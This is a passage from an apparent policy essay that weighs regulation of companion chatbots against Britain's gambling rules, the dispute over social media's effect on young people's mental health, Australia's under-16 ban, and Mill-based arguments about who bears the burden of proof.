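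He gave arguments for and against allowing gambling-houses. The case for them is that making money from an act cannot turn it into a crime, and that people should be as free to encourage the act as others are to discourage it. The case against them is that the state may not punish gamblers for a choice that concerns only themselves, but it may treat the wisdom of gambling as an open question and keep away persuaders who stand to profit. Gamblers would lose nothing by deciding for themselves, wisely or foolishly, without "the arts of persons who stimulate their inclinations" for profit. On this view, people could gamble at home or in a members' club of their own, but not in a public gambling-house. Such houses would survive in secret, but only people who looked for them would find them.

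Mill saw "considerable force" in the second argument but would not say whether it was sufficient. He was troubled by the anomaly of punishing the accessory while the principal goes free. It is hard to see why providing the table should be punished if gambling itself is not wrong enough to punish. The political scientist Mark Tunick thinks, in *John Stuart Mill's Passage on Pimps and the Limits on Free Speech*, that the passage shows Mill seriously considering a limit on speech for a reason other than preventing harm, namely that paid solicitation undermines people's ability to make their own decisions.

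Mill was more definite about the alcohol trade. He argued that sellers' interest in drunkenness could not justify banning them, because moderate drinkers need them too. He still called that interest "a real evil" and thought it justified restrictions on sellers that would otherwise infringe liberty. But he opposed letting the state reduce the number of beer-houses to make drink harder to get, because that would inconvenience everyone on account of the people who would abuse easy access.

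Companion companies resemble Mill's drink sellers, since many of their customers use the product without trouble. His reasoning would let a legislature regulate how the companies solicit users, for example by banning messages that press users to stay when they say goodbye, but not limit the supply of companions to reduce temptation. Someone who runs a free model on their own computer is more like a gambler at a friend's card table, because nobody profits from keeping them in conversation.

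### How many people gambling harms

In 2024, the Lancet Public Health Commission on Gambling, an international panel, estimated that about 448 million adults worldwide were at some risk of harm from gambling and at least 80 million had gambling disorder, a recognised health condition (University of Glasgow, *Lancet Commission*). The risk depends heavily on the product. The panel estimated that the disorder could affect 15.8% of adults who use online casinos or slots and 8.9% of those who bet on sports (Monash University, *Urgent global action needed on gambling harms, international experts say*).

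The Gambling Commission, Britain's regulator, publishes more detailed figures in its *Gambling Survey for Great Britain*. The survey uses the Problem Gambling Severity Index, nine questions about symptoms and consequences that give a score from 0 to 27. In 2025, 2.4% of adults, or about 1.3 million people, scored 8 or more, which means gambling has harmed them and they may have lost control of it. Among people who had gambled in the past year, the figure was 4.0%. It was at least five times higher among those who had played online slots, which are digital fruit machines. In England, 4.5% of adults in the most deprived areas scored 8 or more, compared with 1.2% in the least deprived.

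The industry disputes the total. In evidence to the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Social and economic impact of the gambling industry* (2026), the consultant Dan Waugh said the older Health Survey for England implies only about 350,000 problem gamblers, though he considered even that number serious. The Commission attributes much of the gap to interviewers, since people admit to less face to face than online. But according to Tupikova's *Gambling Commission GSGB* (2026), the Commission acknowledged in December 2026 that its survey may overestimate how many people gamble.

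Britain has a standard index for problem gambling and a yearly survey of about 20,000 people, but its estimates of how common the problem is still differ by a factor of nearly four. There is no index as well established for compulsive chatbot use, so any precise percentage of people affected is unlikely to be very reliable.

Gambling also harms people who do not gamble. The Gambling Commission found that someone else's gambling affected 9% of adults. Of these, 73.7% reported consequences for their health, 65.3% for their relationships and 42.5% for their money or other resources. Some of this is harm to others in Mill's strict sense, because the gambler may have had a duty to support their children with the money they lost. Time spent with a companion chatbot seldom breaches a duty of that kind.

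Most gamblers report nothing of this kind. The Gambling Commission found that 42% of gamblers rated the last time they gambled positively, 36% were neutral and 22% rated it negatively, while 69% said they gambled because it was fun. A general rule restricts this majority too, although they don't need its protection.

### Where the revenue comes from

In the Patterns of Play study, researchers from the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) and the University of Liverpool obtained a year's records for 139,152 online accounts from seven large operators. The 10% of accounts that staked the most, £4,568 or more over the year, provided 79% of the operators' revenue, according to Focus Gaming News' *New UK study finds 79% of online gaming revenue comes from 10%*. The heavy spenders included many people from very deprived areas, according to the University of Liverpool.

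This does not mean that problem gamblers provided 79% of the revenue. Many ordinary businesses depend on a small share of their customers, and a rich gambler can lose thousands of pounds without difficulty. To connect revenue with harm, researchers need to know which customers are in trouble. Fiedler et al. (2019) explain that the answer depends on two quantities:

problem gamblers' share of revenue = their share of all gamblers × (their average spending ÷ average spending of all gamblers)

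In a December 2025 debate, a speaker cited a House of Lords committee's finding that 60% of the gambling industry's profits came from the 5% of customers who were problem gamblers or at risk of becoming so (Parallel Parliament, 2025). If that is right, the average profit from these customers was 12 times the average across all customers. The concentration was lower in a British survey of regular sports bettors, in which the 14.1% who scored 3 or more on the severity index accounted for 43.5% of self-reported spending.

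Either figure makes the seller's interest look worse than it did in Mill's example. A brewer with mostly moderate customers could still prosper if every drunkard in town sobered up, but a casino that gets 60% of its profits from people who have a gambling problem or are close to one would lose most of its profits if they recovered.

The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm* (2026) concluded that the industry relied particularly on a few high-spending customers, and recommended a comprehensive ban on gambling advertising, with some exemptions. The ban would be close to the policy Mill could not decide about, because it would remove the solicitation but leave gambling legal. Grainne Hurst, who runs the industry's trade body, the Betting and Gaming Council, had told the committee that there was little evidence that advertising caused harm. She quoted a government review that had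 found a link between advertising and participation but little sign that advertising caused gambling disorder.

### Britain's rules for online slots

Britain has applied several rules to every adult player to protect a minority. Lewis Silkin's *Gambling Commission publishes assessment of online games design changes* (2023) lists four features of online slots that the Gambling Commission banned in October 2021: spins faster than 2.5 seconds, automatic play, tools that speed up the game or give an illusion of control, and celebrations of a "win" that returns no more than the player staked.

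The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* found that people played less intensely after the changes. Long sessions became less common, and players did not raise their stakes to make up for the slower spins. The assessment found no evidence that leisure gamblers enjoyed the games less or that players had moved to illegal sites. One reason the rules took so little away from most people, the Commission notes, is that many had never used the banned features or played that fast.

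Players, however, were no better at stopping when they had meant to. The Gambling Commission could not tell whether the rules had reduced problem gambling, because the method of the national health survey had changed in the meantime. The Commission counted 35.6 billion spins in the six months before the rules took effect and 36.5 billion in the six months after, and slots revenue continued to rise.

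Limits on stakes for online slots followed in 2025. The maximum became £5 a spin for all adults on April 9, and £2 for people aged 18 to 24 on May 21. The UK government's *Maximum stake limit for online slots games in Great Britain* argued that slots carry a risk that comes from the product itself, and that machines in betting shops and arcades already had limits while online games had none. The new limits are still loose, since a player making one £5 spin every 2.5 seconds can stake £7,200 in an hour, though most of it normally comes back as winnings.

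The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) compares the first three months of 2026 with the same months of 2025, before the limits. Yield, the amount operators keep after paying out winnings, fell from an average of £4.01 per session to £3.82, and sessions of over an hour fell by 12%. Some operators had changed how they measure sessions, so these falls may not show that the limits worked. Total yield from slots rose by 12% while the number of active accounts rose by 6%, so the average loss per account was nearly 6% higher than a year earlier. The limits might still have protected the heaviest players, which an average would not show, and losses might have risen faster without them.

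Tupikova (2026) reports in *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn* that online casino yield, which includes slots, grew by 14.8% in the limits' first year. The share of adults scoring zero on the severity index barely changed between 2023 and 2025, according to the Gambling Commission, but the limits were in force for only part of that period. NatCen is evaluating the limits, and the Gambling Commission expects the first findings by the end of 2026.

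### Financial checks and voluntary limits

A stake limit restricts careful and reckless players alike, but Britain's planned financial risk assessments are more selective. Operators will consult credit reference agencies about customers who deposit unusually large sums (Rhodes, 2026, *Financial risk assessments update*). The first stage will cover people who deposit more than £5,000, net of withdrawals, in 24 hours. The final thresholds will be £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days, with lower ones for people under 25.

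In a pilot, high spenders were two to five times more likely than other consumers to have defaulted on a debt in the previous year. If a check reveals serious difficulties, the operator might stop sending promotions or help the customer set a limit. Rhodes expects fewer than 3% of accounts to need an assessment, and 97% of those assessments to require no documents from the customer. *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the Commission said in November it would confirm the timetable for the first stage at the end of the year.

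The checks will miss people who get into financial trouble by losing smaller sums. Someone on a low income can fall behind with the rent by losing £200 a month, far below any of the thresholds. Rhodes defends the high thresholds by arguing that credit information is sensitive and operators should see it only when spending is high. Lower thresholds would protect more people, but they would also mean looking into the finances of many more who are in no difficulty.

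Voluntary tools avoid that problem because players apply them to themselves. A player can set a limit on deposits. Operators had until September 30, 2026, to offer a standard limit that counts all the money paid in and ignores winnings, according to AlienWP's *UK Gambling Commission extends deposit limit deadline to September 2026*. Players can also exclude themselves entirely by registering with GamStop, the national scheme for online gambling, which locks them out of every licensed site for a period they choose and cannot cut short. Even a strict follower of Mill could accept this, since the player has asked for the restriction.

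Such tools work only if people first recognise the problem and act on it. Only 47.3% of gamblers who scored 8 or more on the severity index had sought any kind of support in the past year. GamStop also has no power over unlicensed sites, which may accept the customers it turns away.

### The objection from ordinary players

Vaughan Lewis, a former gambling executive who advises the Betting and Gaming Council, spoke to the House of Lords Liaison Committee in defence of the majority of gamblers, who are not harmed. He called himself "a very enthusiastic gambler" and objected to blanket restrictions that treat people like him as if gambling were harming them. He preferred targeted measures, and warned that players who dislike checks would move to illegal sites. That morning, one such site had emailed him to advertise its lack of identity checks.

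Lewis has a commercial interest, but this is essentially Mill's objection to closing beer-houses. Mill accepted a special restriction on a man whom drink had made violent, but wanted other drinkers left alone. The strength of the objection depends on what the rule takes away. Most players noticed no loss from the 2021 design rules. The stake limit stops a wealthy player from making the £20 spins he enjoys, although he can still play the same game for £5.

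Targeting also has a drawback, as Lewis's own complaint about document checks shows. An operator cannot identify players in trouble without checking everyone's spending, and some people would rather accept a limit on their stakes than let a casino see their credit record.

If most of the profit from gambling comes from people it harms, their losses help pay for the free bets and polished games that other players enjoy. Those players can fairly object to losing a pleasure because of other people's problems, but they have no right to have the people harmed subsidise it.

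### The heaviest chatbot users

Nobody outside the companies knows whether chatbot use is as concentrated as gambling. Phang and colleagues found that a small number of ChatGPT users had a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, but they did not measure what those users were worth to OpenAI or how many of them came to harm.

To settle the matter, companies would have to disclose what share of conversation time and revenue comes from the heaviest 1%, 5% and 10% of users. The figures should cover a full year, because in gambling the heaviest players' share of losses grows as the period gets longer and casual players come and go. They should also separate companionship and personal advice from other uses. Otherwise, the heaviest users would include programmers who have ChatGPT open all day.

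Usage records cannot identify who is in trouble, so researchers would also need permission to match those records with survey answers from current and former users. Patterns of Play did something similar by following up its account data with a survey of 1,806 customers. The British gambling survey also asks people who have thought about or attempted suicide whether gambling had anything to do with it. Asking the same question about chatbots would be more informative than OpenAI's count of suicidal conversations, although people can be wrong about causes.

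The formula from Fiedler et al. works for time as well as money. Suppose 3% of a companion's users were struggling to stop and talked to it eight times as much as the average user. They would account for 24% of total conversation time. The share would be the same if 12% were struggling and talked twice as much as average, but the sensible response might differ. The first pattern would be a reason to find and help a few very heavy users. The second would suggest that something in the product was causing trouble for many people whose use looked fairly normal.

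Chatbot companies may earn revenue differently from casinos. A casino earns more with each bet a customer loses, but a chatbot company that charges a flat monthly fee earns the same whether a subscriber talks for ten minutes a day or five hours. Longer use also costs the company more to provide. The company wants the subscriber to renew, but this gives it a weaker reason to encourage excessive use. Advertising or in-app currency would make its incentives more like a casino's, because revenue would rise with use. Regulators should therefore consider how a companion chatbot makes money as well as what it says.

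The British measures have fairly close counterparts:

| Gambling measure | Chatbot counterpart | Cost to an untroubled adult |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on automatic play and very fast spins | Limits on messages that urge users to stay or return | Very small |
| Maximum stake | Daily time limit for all adults | Loss of long conversations they value |
| Financial risk assessment | Check-in after exceptionally heavy use | Some loss of privacy |
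| Deposit limit | Time or spending cap that the user sets | None |
| Self-exclusion | Block on all companion apps at the user's request | Possible identity checks |

Limits on re-engagement messages are the easiest to defend. When a company notifies someone who has not opened the app for three days that their companion is lonely, it is soliciting a user whose return it has a financial interest in. A law could require companies to keep such messages off by default, and people who like a good-morning message could still turn them on. Spending caps make sense for apps that sell in-app currency, but would add little where everyone pays the same subscription.

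Self-exclusion would be harder to copy. GamStop works because licensed operators already verify their customers' identities. Most companion apps do not, so a shared register would require them to identify users who now use false names. Legislators would also have to decide whether people who excluded themselves from companion apps would lose access to general assistants, which they might need for work. Letting users exclude themselves from a single app would avoid both problems, but they could download another.

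A compulsory time limit on chatbot use is the counterpart of the stake limit in gambling, but the stake limit is much easier to justify because gambling losses are measured in pounds. A loss of £1,000 is an imperfect measure of harm, since some of it may have paid for an enjoyable evening, but almost everyone would rather have kept the money. Officials can compare the loss with a person's income and add it to other people's losses.

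Hours have no such common value. Four hours with a companion might replace sleep, a visit from a daughter or an evening of television, and the user may consider them the best or the worst part of the day. Pricing them at the user's wage would value a retired person's time at nothing. Even in gambling, the Commission does not treat a large deposit as proof of trouble, and will have operators check for unpaid debts before they act. No agency keeps an equivalent record of whether users regret their time with a companion, so a provider that wanted to know would have to ask them.

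## The social media precedent

Governments have restricted social media while researchers still disagree about how much it harms young people, whereas they restricted smoking after researchers had established that it kills. Some advocates of early chatbot rules conclude that governments waited too long to regulate social media, while critics of the social media laws think legislators acted on weak evidence.

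### The dispute over young people's mental health

The American social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media were the main cause of the rise in anxiety and depression among teenagers in the 2010s. He and his colleague Zach Rausch restated the case in *Social media is harming adolescents*, in the *World Happiness Report 2026*. They are confident that ordinary use is not reasonably safe for adolescents now. They treat it as a separate question whether the spread of social media caused much of the earlier rise in mental illness, and think it probably did, but admit that this is harder to prove.

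Haidt and Rausch know of no researcher who denies that millions of adolescents suffer direct harms on social media, such as harassment and blackmail. In an internal Instagram survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. The debate is mainly about whether long hours on social media gradually make people depressed or anxious. The table gives the main figures that Haidt and Rausch discuss.

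| Evidence | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of 10,904 UK 14-year-olds | Depression was about twice as common with five or more hours of use a day as with under one hour | Depressed teenagers may spend more time online |
| Review of 226 studies by Jeff Hancock and colleagues | Correlation of 0.01 with overall well-being, 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety | A correlation does not identify the cause |
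| Review of 27 experiments by Christopher Ferguson | Cutting back improved well-being by 0.088 standard deviations, which could be due to chance | It combined very different experiments, some lasting only a day or two |
| A larger review of 32 experiments | Cutting back reduced depression by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28 | Participants knew they had cut back and may have expected to feel better |

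A correlation of 0.13 means social media use statistically accounts for less than 2% of the variation in depression between people. Many sceptics consider this too small to justify new laws. Haidt and Rausch reply that averages across all teenagers hide a larger risk to girls who are heavy users. They could be right, but heavy users are only about twice as likely as light users to be depressed, far less than the tenfold risk of lung cancer among smokers. By Cornfield's reasoning, a hidden cause such as a troubled home could explain that difference if it were at least twice as common among heavy users, which is easy to imagine.

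The developmental psychologist Candice Odgers argued in *Nature* that causation may run the other way, with young people who already have mental health problems using social media more, or differently. Haidt and Rausch say that the three studies she cited do not support her argument, and that most of the recent studies find that heavier use predicts later depression. They accept that some studies find effects in both directions.

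Experiments avoid this difficulty because the researchers decide who cuts back. Other researchers reanalysed Ferguson's data and found that breaks of under a week made people feel worse by 0.175 standard deviations, while longer breaks made them feel better by 0.156. Withdrawal could explain the difference, but subgroup differences can also be due to chance. Many participants in these experiments were college students, so the results apply more directly to young adults than to 13-year-olds.

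Haidt and Rausch use arithmetic like Geoffrey Rose's to argue that small effects matter. Scores on a standard well-being scale average about 51, with a standard deviation of 7, and a score below 41 suggests clinical depression. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 7.7% of people fall below 41. Raising everyone's score by 0.22 standard deviations, the average benefit in experiments on cutting back on social media, would reduce that share by roughly a third, to about 5.0%. The calculation assumes that everyone benefits equally. If the people who gained most were already doing well, the reduction would be smaller.

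Sceptics also doubt that social media explains the historical trend. Ferguson (2026), in *The Kids Are All Right Online*, warns that graphs of rising distress often cover a conveniently short period, and that such trends rise and fall without a known cause. Grimes and Ohakpougwu (2026), in *Panic First, Evidence Later*, collect objections from six researchers, one of which is that international data do not fit Haidt's account. Another chapter of the *World Happiness Report*, quoted in Commbox's *World Happiness Report 2026*, found that among girls in the UK and Ireland, a strong sense of belonging at school was associated with four times the gain in life satisfaction associated with low social media use. In a TED talk quoted by Masnick and Beadon, Odgers pointed out that teenage violence, drinking and pregnancy have fallen to historic lows.

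The two sides also disagree about how much evidence is needed to justify a restriction. Haidt and Rausch ask readers to apply the standard of a civil trial and decide whether social media is more likely than not to be unsafe. They reason that a mistaken restriction would do children little harm, since they would only have to wait until 16, while wrongly doing nothing could harm millions. Their critics want stronger evidence that social media causes the harm, and that the effect is large enough to matter, before governments restrict it.

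Even experts who review the research can draw on very different evidence. In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) compared three influential reports by scientific organisations. The reports reached different conclusions, and less than 1% of their sources overlapped. A legislator who relied on one of them could easily have thought the science was more settled than it was.

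The experiments provide reasonable evidence that cutting back on social media helps some young people a little. The evidence that social media caused the rise in mental illness across whole countries is much weaker.

### Australia's minimum age of 16

Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required ten large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalty. eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, reported early success in *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026), but later surveys of children were less encouraging.

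The regulator's first evaluation, eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), followed 803 children aged 10 to 15 from just before the law took effect until about three months after. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used one in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%, partly because children can view some platforms without an account or borrow someone else's. Half of the children who still had accounts said the platform had not asked them to confirm their age.

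Most children reported little or no change in their well-being. The share of parents who did not know their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. More encouragingly for the law's supporters, the share of children who thought that those without social media were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%.

Later research also found little change. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a July 2026 survey of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15, of whom 105 had kept or created an account. Their daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in 2024. The government has responded with tougher enforcement. It said in June that it would double the maximum fine, according to The Straits Times' *Australia toughens kids’ social media ban, doubles potential penalties for tech firms* (2026), and in October that it would sue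 five platforms, according to The News International's *Australia to sue 5 tech giants over under-16 social media ban* (2026).

Ferguson concludes that Australia's ban was unnecessary and did not work. The early results support the claim that it did not work, because most of the children went on using social media. But this also means the results provide little evidence about how children would fare without social media, and so about whether the ban was unnecessary. For the same reason, Haidt and Rausch cannot yet count Australia as evidence in their favour.

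### The K.G.M. verdict and addictive design

On March 25, 2026, while the scientific dispute continued, a Los Angeles jury decided one woman's case against Meta and YouTube. The 20-year-old, known in court as K.G.M., said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. The jury found that both companies had been negligent and had failed to warn of the danger, and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. Ten of the twelve jurors sided with her on every question, according to Good Morning America.

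Section 230, a provision of federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) explains that the plaintiff's lawyers therefore concentrated on design, including autoplay and endless feeds. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation. It also found that the companies had acted with malice, Fortune (2026) reported. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports that the jury added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube.

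The judge refused a new trial in June. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and YouTube is also appealing, according to News Radio 610's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). Scientific American reported that the companies had argued at trial that their platforms were safe for most young users. Even if that is true, a careless design could still have injured one particular user. Legislators also cannot tell from the verdict how many other users the design has injured.

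California's legislature also targeted design in its 2026 law, which restricts addictive features for users under 16. Such laws usually cover features such as autoplay, notifications and personalised feeds. Children can keep using the product, but some of what draws them back is removed, much as Britain slowed down online slots without banning them.

### Why the rules mostly cover minors

Nearly all these measures protect children, although some of the best evidence that people feel better without social media comes from adults. *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026) describes an experiment by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues, who recruited 2,743 Facebook users. Half the users asked for at least $100 to give it up for a month. The researchers randomly chose half of those who would accept less than $102 and paid them to deactivate their accounts for four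 weeks. These people became happier, less anxious and less depressed than those who stayed on Facebook. The improvement was about 25–40% of what people typically gain from therapy.

Yet after their happier month, they still wanted a median of about $86 to stay off Facebook for another. They may not have noticed the improvement, or they may have cared about something besides their mood. Sunstein notes that they knew less about politics than those who had stayed on Facebook, and they may also have missed their friends. An adult can reasonably accept a little more anxiety to stay informed.

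Legislators have not used such results to ban adults from Facebook. This is consistent with Mill's harm principle, which he did not apply to children. It also suggests that many people who are deeply worried about social media still think adults should decide for themselves. Haidt and Rausch's argument about the consequences of mistakes is much weaker for adults. A 14-year-old who loses an account can have one again in two years, but adults would not outgrow a ban on companion chatbots.

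The effects of internet use may also differ by age. Haidt and Rausch cite an estimate from more than 30 European countries that internet use reduced well-being among Generation Z but had almost no effect, or a positive one, among older adults. Findings about teenagers on Instagram are therefore a poor reason to restrict what older adults may say to a chatbot.

Legislators' choice to start with children does not prove that restrictions on adults would be wrong. They may have started there because it was politically easier, or because American courts strongly protect adults' speech. The K.G.M. verdict could also affect adults, since a company that fears more lawsuits might remove an addictive feature for everyone.

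### Age checks as a cost to adults

Australia's age limit burdens adults in much the same way as California's chatbot law, because platforms have to find out who is over 16. They cannot rely on users' stated ages alone, so they must estimate age or ask for proof of identity.

When a service has far more adult users than children, many of the users its age estimates flag as children may be adults. Suppose a service has 10 million adult users and 500,000 users under 16, and its software correctly flags 80% of the children but also flags 3% of the adults. It would flag 400,000 children and 300,000 adults. More than two in five of those flagged would be adults, who would have to prove their age or lose their accounts. Most of these adults would probably be young, since a 19-year-old is more easily mistaken for a child than a 60-year-old is.

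A looser age check would inconvenience fewer adults but miss more children. Among the Australian children who kept their accounts, 18.2% said a platform had wrongly estimated their age. Many others had faced no check at all, so a well-enforced age limit would probably burden adults more than Australia's did in its first months.

The online forum Reddit has challenged the law partly on privacy grounds. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) reports that Reddit and a rights group, the Digital Freedom Project, also argued in November that the law interferes with political communication.

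Privacy matters even more for chatbots. An adult may tell a companion about an affair, an abortion or thoughts of suicide, and would have good reason to worry if the company also held a copy of their passport. Some adults might stop asking for help. Checks that reveal only that someone is an adult, like the cryptographic ones in California's proposed rules, would greatly reduce this problem, but not for adults who lack the necessary documents or do not trust the method.

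### Two lessons for chatbots

In *We Are Rushing Into the Same Mistakes We Made With Social Media*, Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University, argues that governments have a short "window of opportunity" to act when a technology is new, and that they missed it with social media. By the time the harm was widely apparent, companies depended on keeping users engaged and children had built their social lives around the platforms. She wants legislators to act on companion chatbots before the same thing happens, and accepts that this could sacrifice benefits nobody yet knows about. In *AI companions*, Demanuele and Arai also think the window is still open, and suggest that Canada's existing psychotherapy regulators could oversee chatbots marketed as therapy.

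Bernstein is right that products become harder to change as people and companies come to depend on them. But her argument assumes that social media caused the crisis in young people's mental health, and that causal claim is disputed. The argument is more persuasive about direct harms such as harassment, which companies could have acted on years earlier without waiting for a study of depression. Her argument is also about minors, so her reasons don't necessarily apply to adults. General-purpose assistants may already be getting harder to change, since many adults now use them for both work and companionship.

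Critics draw the opposite lesson. In *The Science is Not Settled*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Alajaji (2026) says that American legislators are rushing to regulate the internet on "shockingly shaky science". A broad restriction can burden everyone immediately while its benefits remain uncertain. A ban can also push people to other services. Australian children used messaging services and online games more often after the age limit took effect, and adults who lost a companion app might turn to a general assistant.

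The two lessons conflict less over modest rules than over bans. A legislature could require companies to share data with researchers and to stop their companion chatbots from begging users to stay, without first deciding whether the chatbots make people lonely. It could also include an evaluation from the start, as Australia did. Even so, a modest rule may achieve little. Wu (2026), in *Governing AI Companionship*, concludes that the effect of legislation against addictive design remains uncertain, and that lawsuits and competition law are more likely to help.

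### Products people wish nobody used

Some users of social media say they would prefer a world without it. In a 2023 study, the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up an app for a month. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. But students would on average have paid to have everyone at their college, including themselves, give up the app. WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* gives these payments as $28 for TikTok and $10 for Instagram.

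Sunstein calls this a product trap. A student who leaves TikTok alone misses the jokes and plans that everyone else is sharing, so each student stays, although many would be happier if they all left. The two payments give a rough measure of what other people's use costs a student who is not on the app:

cost to a non-user = payment needed to leave alone + amount they would pay for everyone to leave

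For TikTok, this is $59 + $28 = $87 a month. For Instagram, it is $57.

These amounts are uncertain. WellBeing International notes that nobody has replicated the study, and people's answers to such questions depend heavily on the wording. In Sunstein's own survey, the median Facebook user would pay $5 a month to use Facebook but wanted $99 to stop. Many students were also content with the apps. Haidt and Rausch report that a third of active TikTok users would have preferred a world without TikTok, so a ban would have overruled the other two-thirds.

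Still, a trap gives the state a reason to act even if people are not choosing badly. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill imagined workers who would all be better off with a nine-hour day but could not get one unless nearly everyone kept to it. He thought a law might then be needed to give effect to their judgement rather than overrule it. Premise 4 of the personal choice argument is weak in such cases, because each person's choice makes the alternative worse for everyone else.

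Companion chatbots do not seem to create the same trap. People join TikTok partly because their friends are there, but a woman who talks to Replika gets much the same conversation whether or not her friends use it. If she deletes the app, she does not miss out on what her friends are doing. She may find it painful to leave because she is attached to the chatbot, but she does not need anyone else to leave with her.

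A trap could still develop in other ways. If companion chatbots did leave a town with less human company, people who missed it might start using them too. Friends might also lose patience with people who bring them problems instead of taking those problems to a chatbot. Competition could have a similar effect with advice chatbots. Once most job applicants use one to polish their applications, someone who would rather write alone may feel obliged to use one too.

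Researchers could test for a trap by asking companion users Bursztyn's two questions, which are how much they would need to be paid to give up their chatbot for a month, and how much if everyone they knew gave theirs up too. If the amounts were about the same, other people's use would not be the reason users stay. If the second amount were much lower, or negative, legislators would have a reason to consider a collective rule even for adults who choose freely.

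## Who should bear the burden of proof

Premise 5 is that whoever would restrict a choice bears the burden of proof. This matters most when the evidence is unclear, as most of the evidence about chatbots is. If trials had clearly shown that companion chatbots seriously harmed many long-term users, hardly anyone would care who had to prove it.

### Three burdens in one phrase

"Burden of proof" can mean the duty to give a moral reason for interfering with someone. It can also mean the duty to produce evidence, by running trials or opening files, which lawyers call the burden of production. Or it can mean the risk of losing the argument if the evidence is still unclear after everyone has seen it, which lawyers call the burden of persuasion.

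Suppose a state suspects that a companion app keeps lonely people awake at night. The state wants to interfere, so it has to explain why it should have a say in when adults sleep. The company knows when people use the app, so the state might require it to supply the records. If the records are inconclusive, legislators still have to decide whether to require changes to the app. The burdens of justifying interference, supplying evidence, and losing if the evidence is inconclusive can fall on different parties.

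| | Who must justify the restriction | Who must produce evidence | Who loses if the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal trial | Prosecution | Prosecution | Prosecution |
| Approval of a new medicine | State, when it sets up the system | Maker | Maker |
| Forced recall of a car | State | Regulator, using defect reports from the maker | Regulator |
| US law restricting the content of protected speech | State | State | State |

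People on both sides tend to argue for one burden of proof and then claim a different one. A libertarian may show that the state must justify coercion, but that doesn't establish that a company may keep its records to itself. A regulator who shows that the company should hand them over still needs a separate argument for taking the product off the market if the records are inconclusive.

### The presumption of liberty

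The presumption of liberty is the view that freedom is the default and that anyone who would restrict it bears the moral burden of justifying the restriction. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), Mill placed the burden on "those who are against liberty". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liberalism* (1996) attributes the same idea to John Locke, who thought that people are naturally free to act without asking anyone's permission.

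Philosophers disagree about how much the presumption in favor of liberty demands. Feinberg, in *Harm to Others* (1984), used it mainly to settle close cases. When the reasons for and against a law are evenly balanced, he thought legislators should leave people free. Gerald Gaus defended a stronger version, in which people don't have to justify acting as they see fit, but anyone who interferes with them must justify doing so. He also thought that a law must be justifiable to each reasonable person it binds. A widow who values her nightly conversations with a companion chatbot may have no reason of her own to accept a ban, however many other people it would help. But she could easily have a reason to accept a rule against chatbots that pretend to suffer when she says goodnight.

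In *Liberty Does Not Require Permission*, Meany (2026) compares the presumption of liberty with the presumption of innocence. Nobody can prove that a choice will have no bad consequences, so people who had to prove it could never act. Officials who want evidence before allowing an experiment are asking for something only the experiment can provide. Meany accepts that a good enough argument can overcome the presumption, and that more severe interference needs a stronger argument.

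This argument is persuasive when applied to a woman who wants to try a companion chatbot. It is less persuasive when applied to the company, because a regulator need not ask it to disprove every imaginable harm. The regulator could ask for something narrower, such as how many users had told the chatbot they were trying to stop. Experiments also produce evidence only if somebody records the results. In the Brookings webinar *AI Companion Bots as a Public Health Issue* (2026), the law professor Sara Gerke pointed out that people talk to chatbots alone, so outsiders do not know what they discuss or how it affects them.

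Some critics deny that liberty is the default. Liberty Fund's *Finding Fault with the Default Theory* objects that people disagree about what counts as restricting liberty, and that one could just as well start from peace or justice. Thomas Hobbes thought people should obey the law and enjoy whatever freedom it left them. The disagreement about what restricts liberty also arises with chatbots. If a state forbade companies to delete a companion without notice, the companies would call the law a restriction, while a user who had talked to their companion for three years might say it protected their freedom.

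The objection shows that the presumption is a moral position and needs a defence. The grounds for premise 1, especially personal sovereignty, provide one, but they do not show that every choice deserves the same protection.

### Mill's doctrine of free trade

In *Liberty, Mill and the Framework of Public Health Ethics* (2012), Powers, Faden and Saghai argue that many choices deserve no presumption in their favor. They want to take "the thumb off the liberty end of the scale" when governments regulate for the sake of health, and they think Mill, who on their reading sorted liberties into three classes, would have agreed.

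| Class | Examples | What the state needs in order to interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Immune | Conscience, expression, authority over one's own body and mind | Nothing is enough |
| Protected by a presumption | Conduct that affects other people's rights or important interests | A reason strong enough to outweigh the presumption |
| No presumption | Marketplace choices affected by rules on labels, adulterated goods, contracts and safety at work | An adequate reason |

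The third class comes from a passage on free trade in *On Liberty*. Mill thought governments should usually leave producers and sellers alone, but he did not base this on the principle of individual liberty. He wrote that restraints on trade are wrong "solely because they do not really produce the results" that governments want from them. If that is the only objection, a restraint that does produce those results is not wrong.

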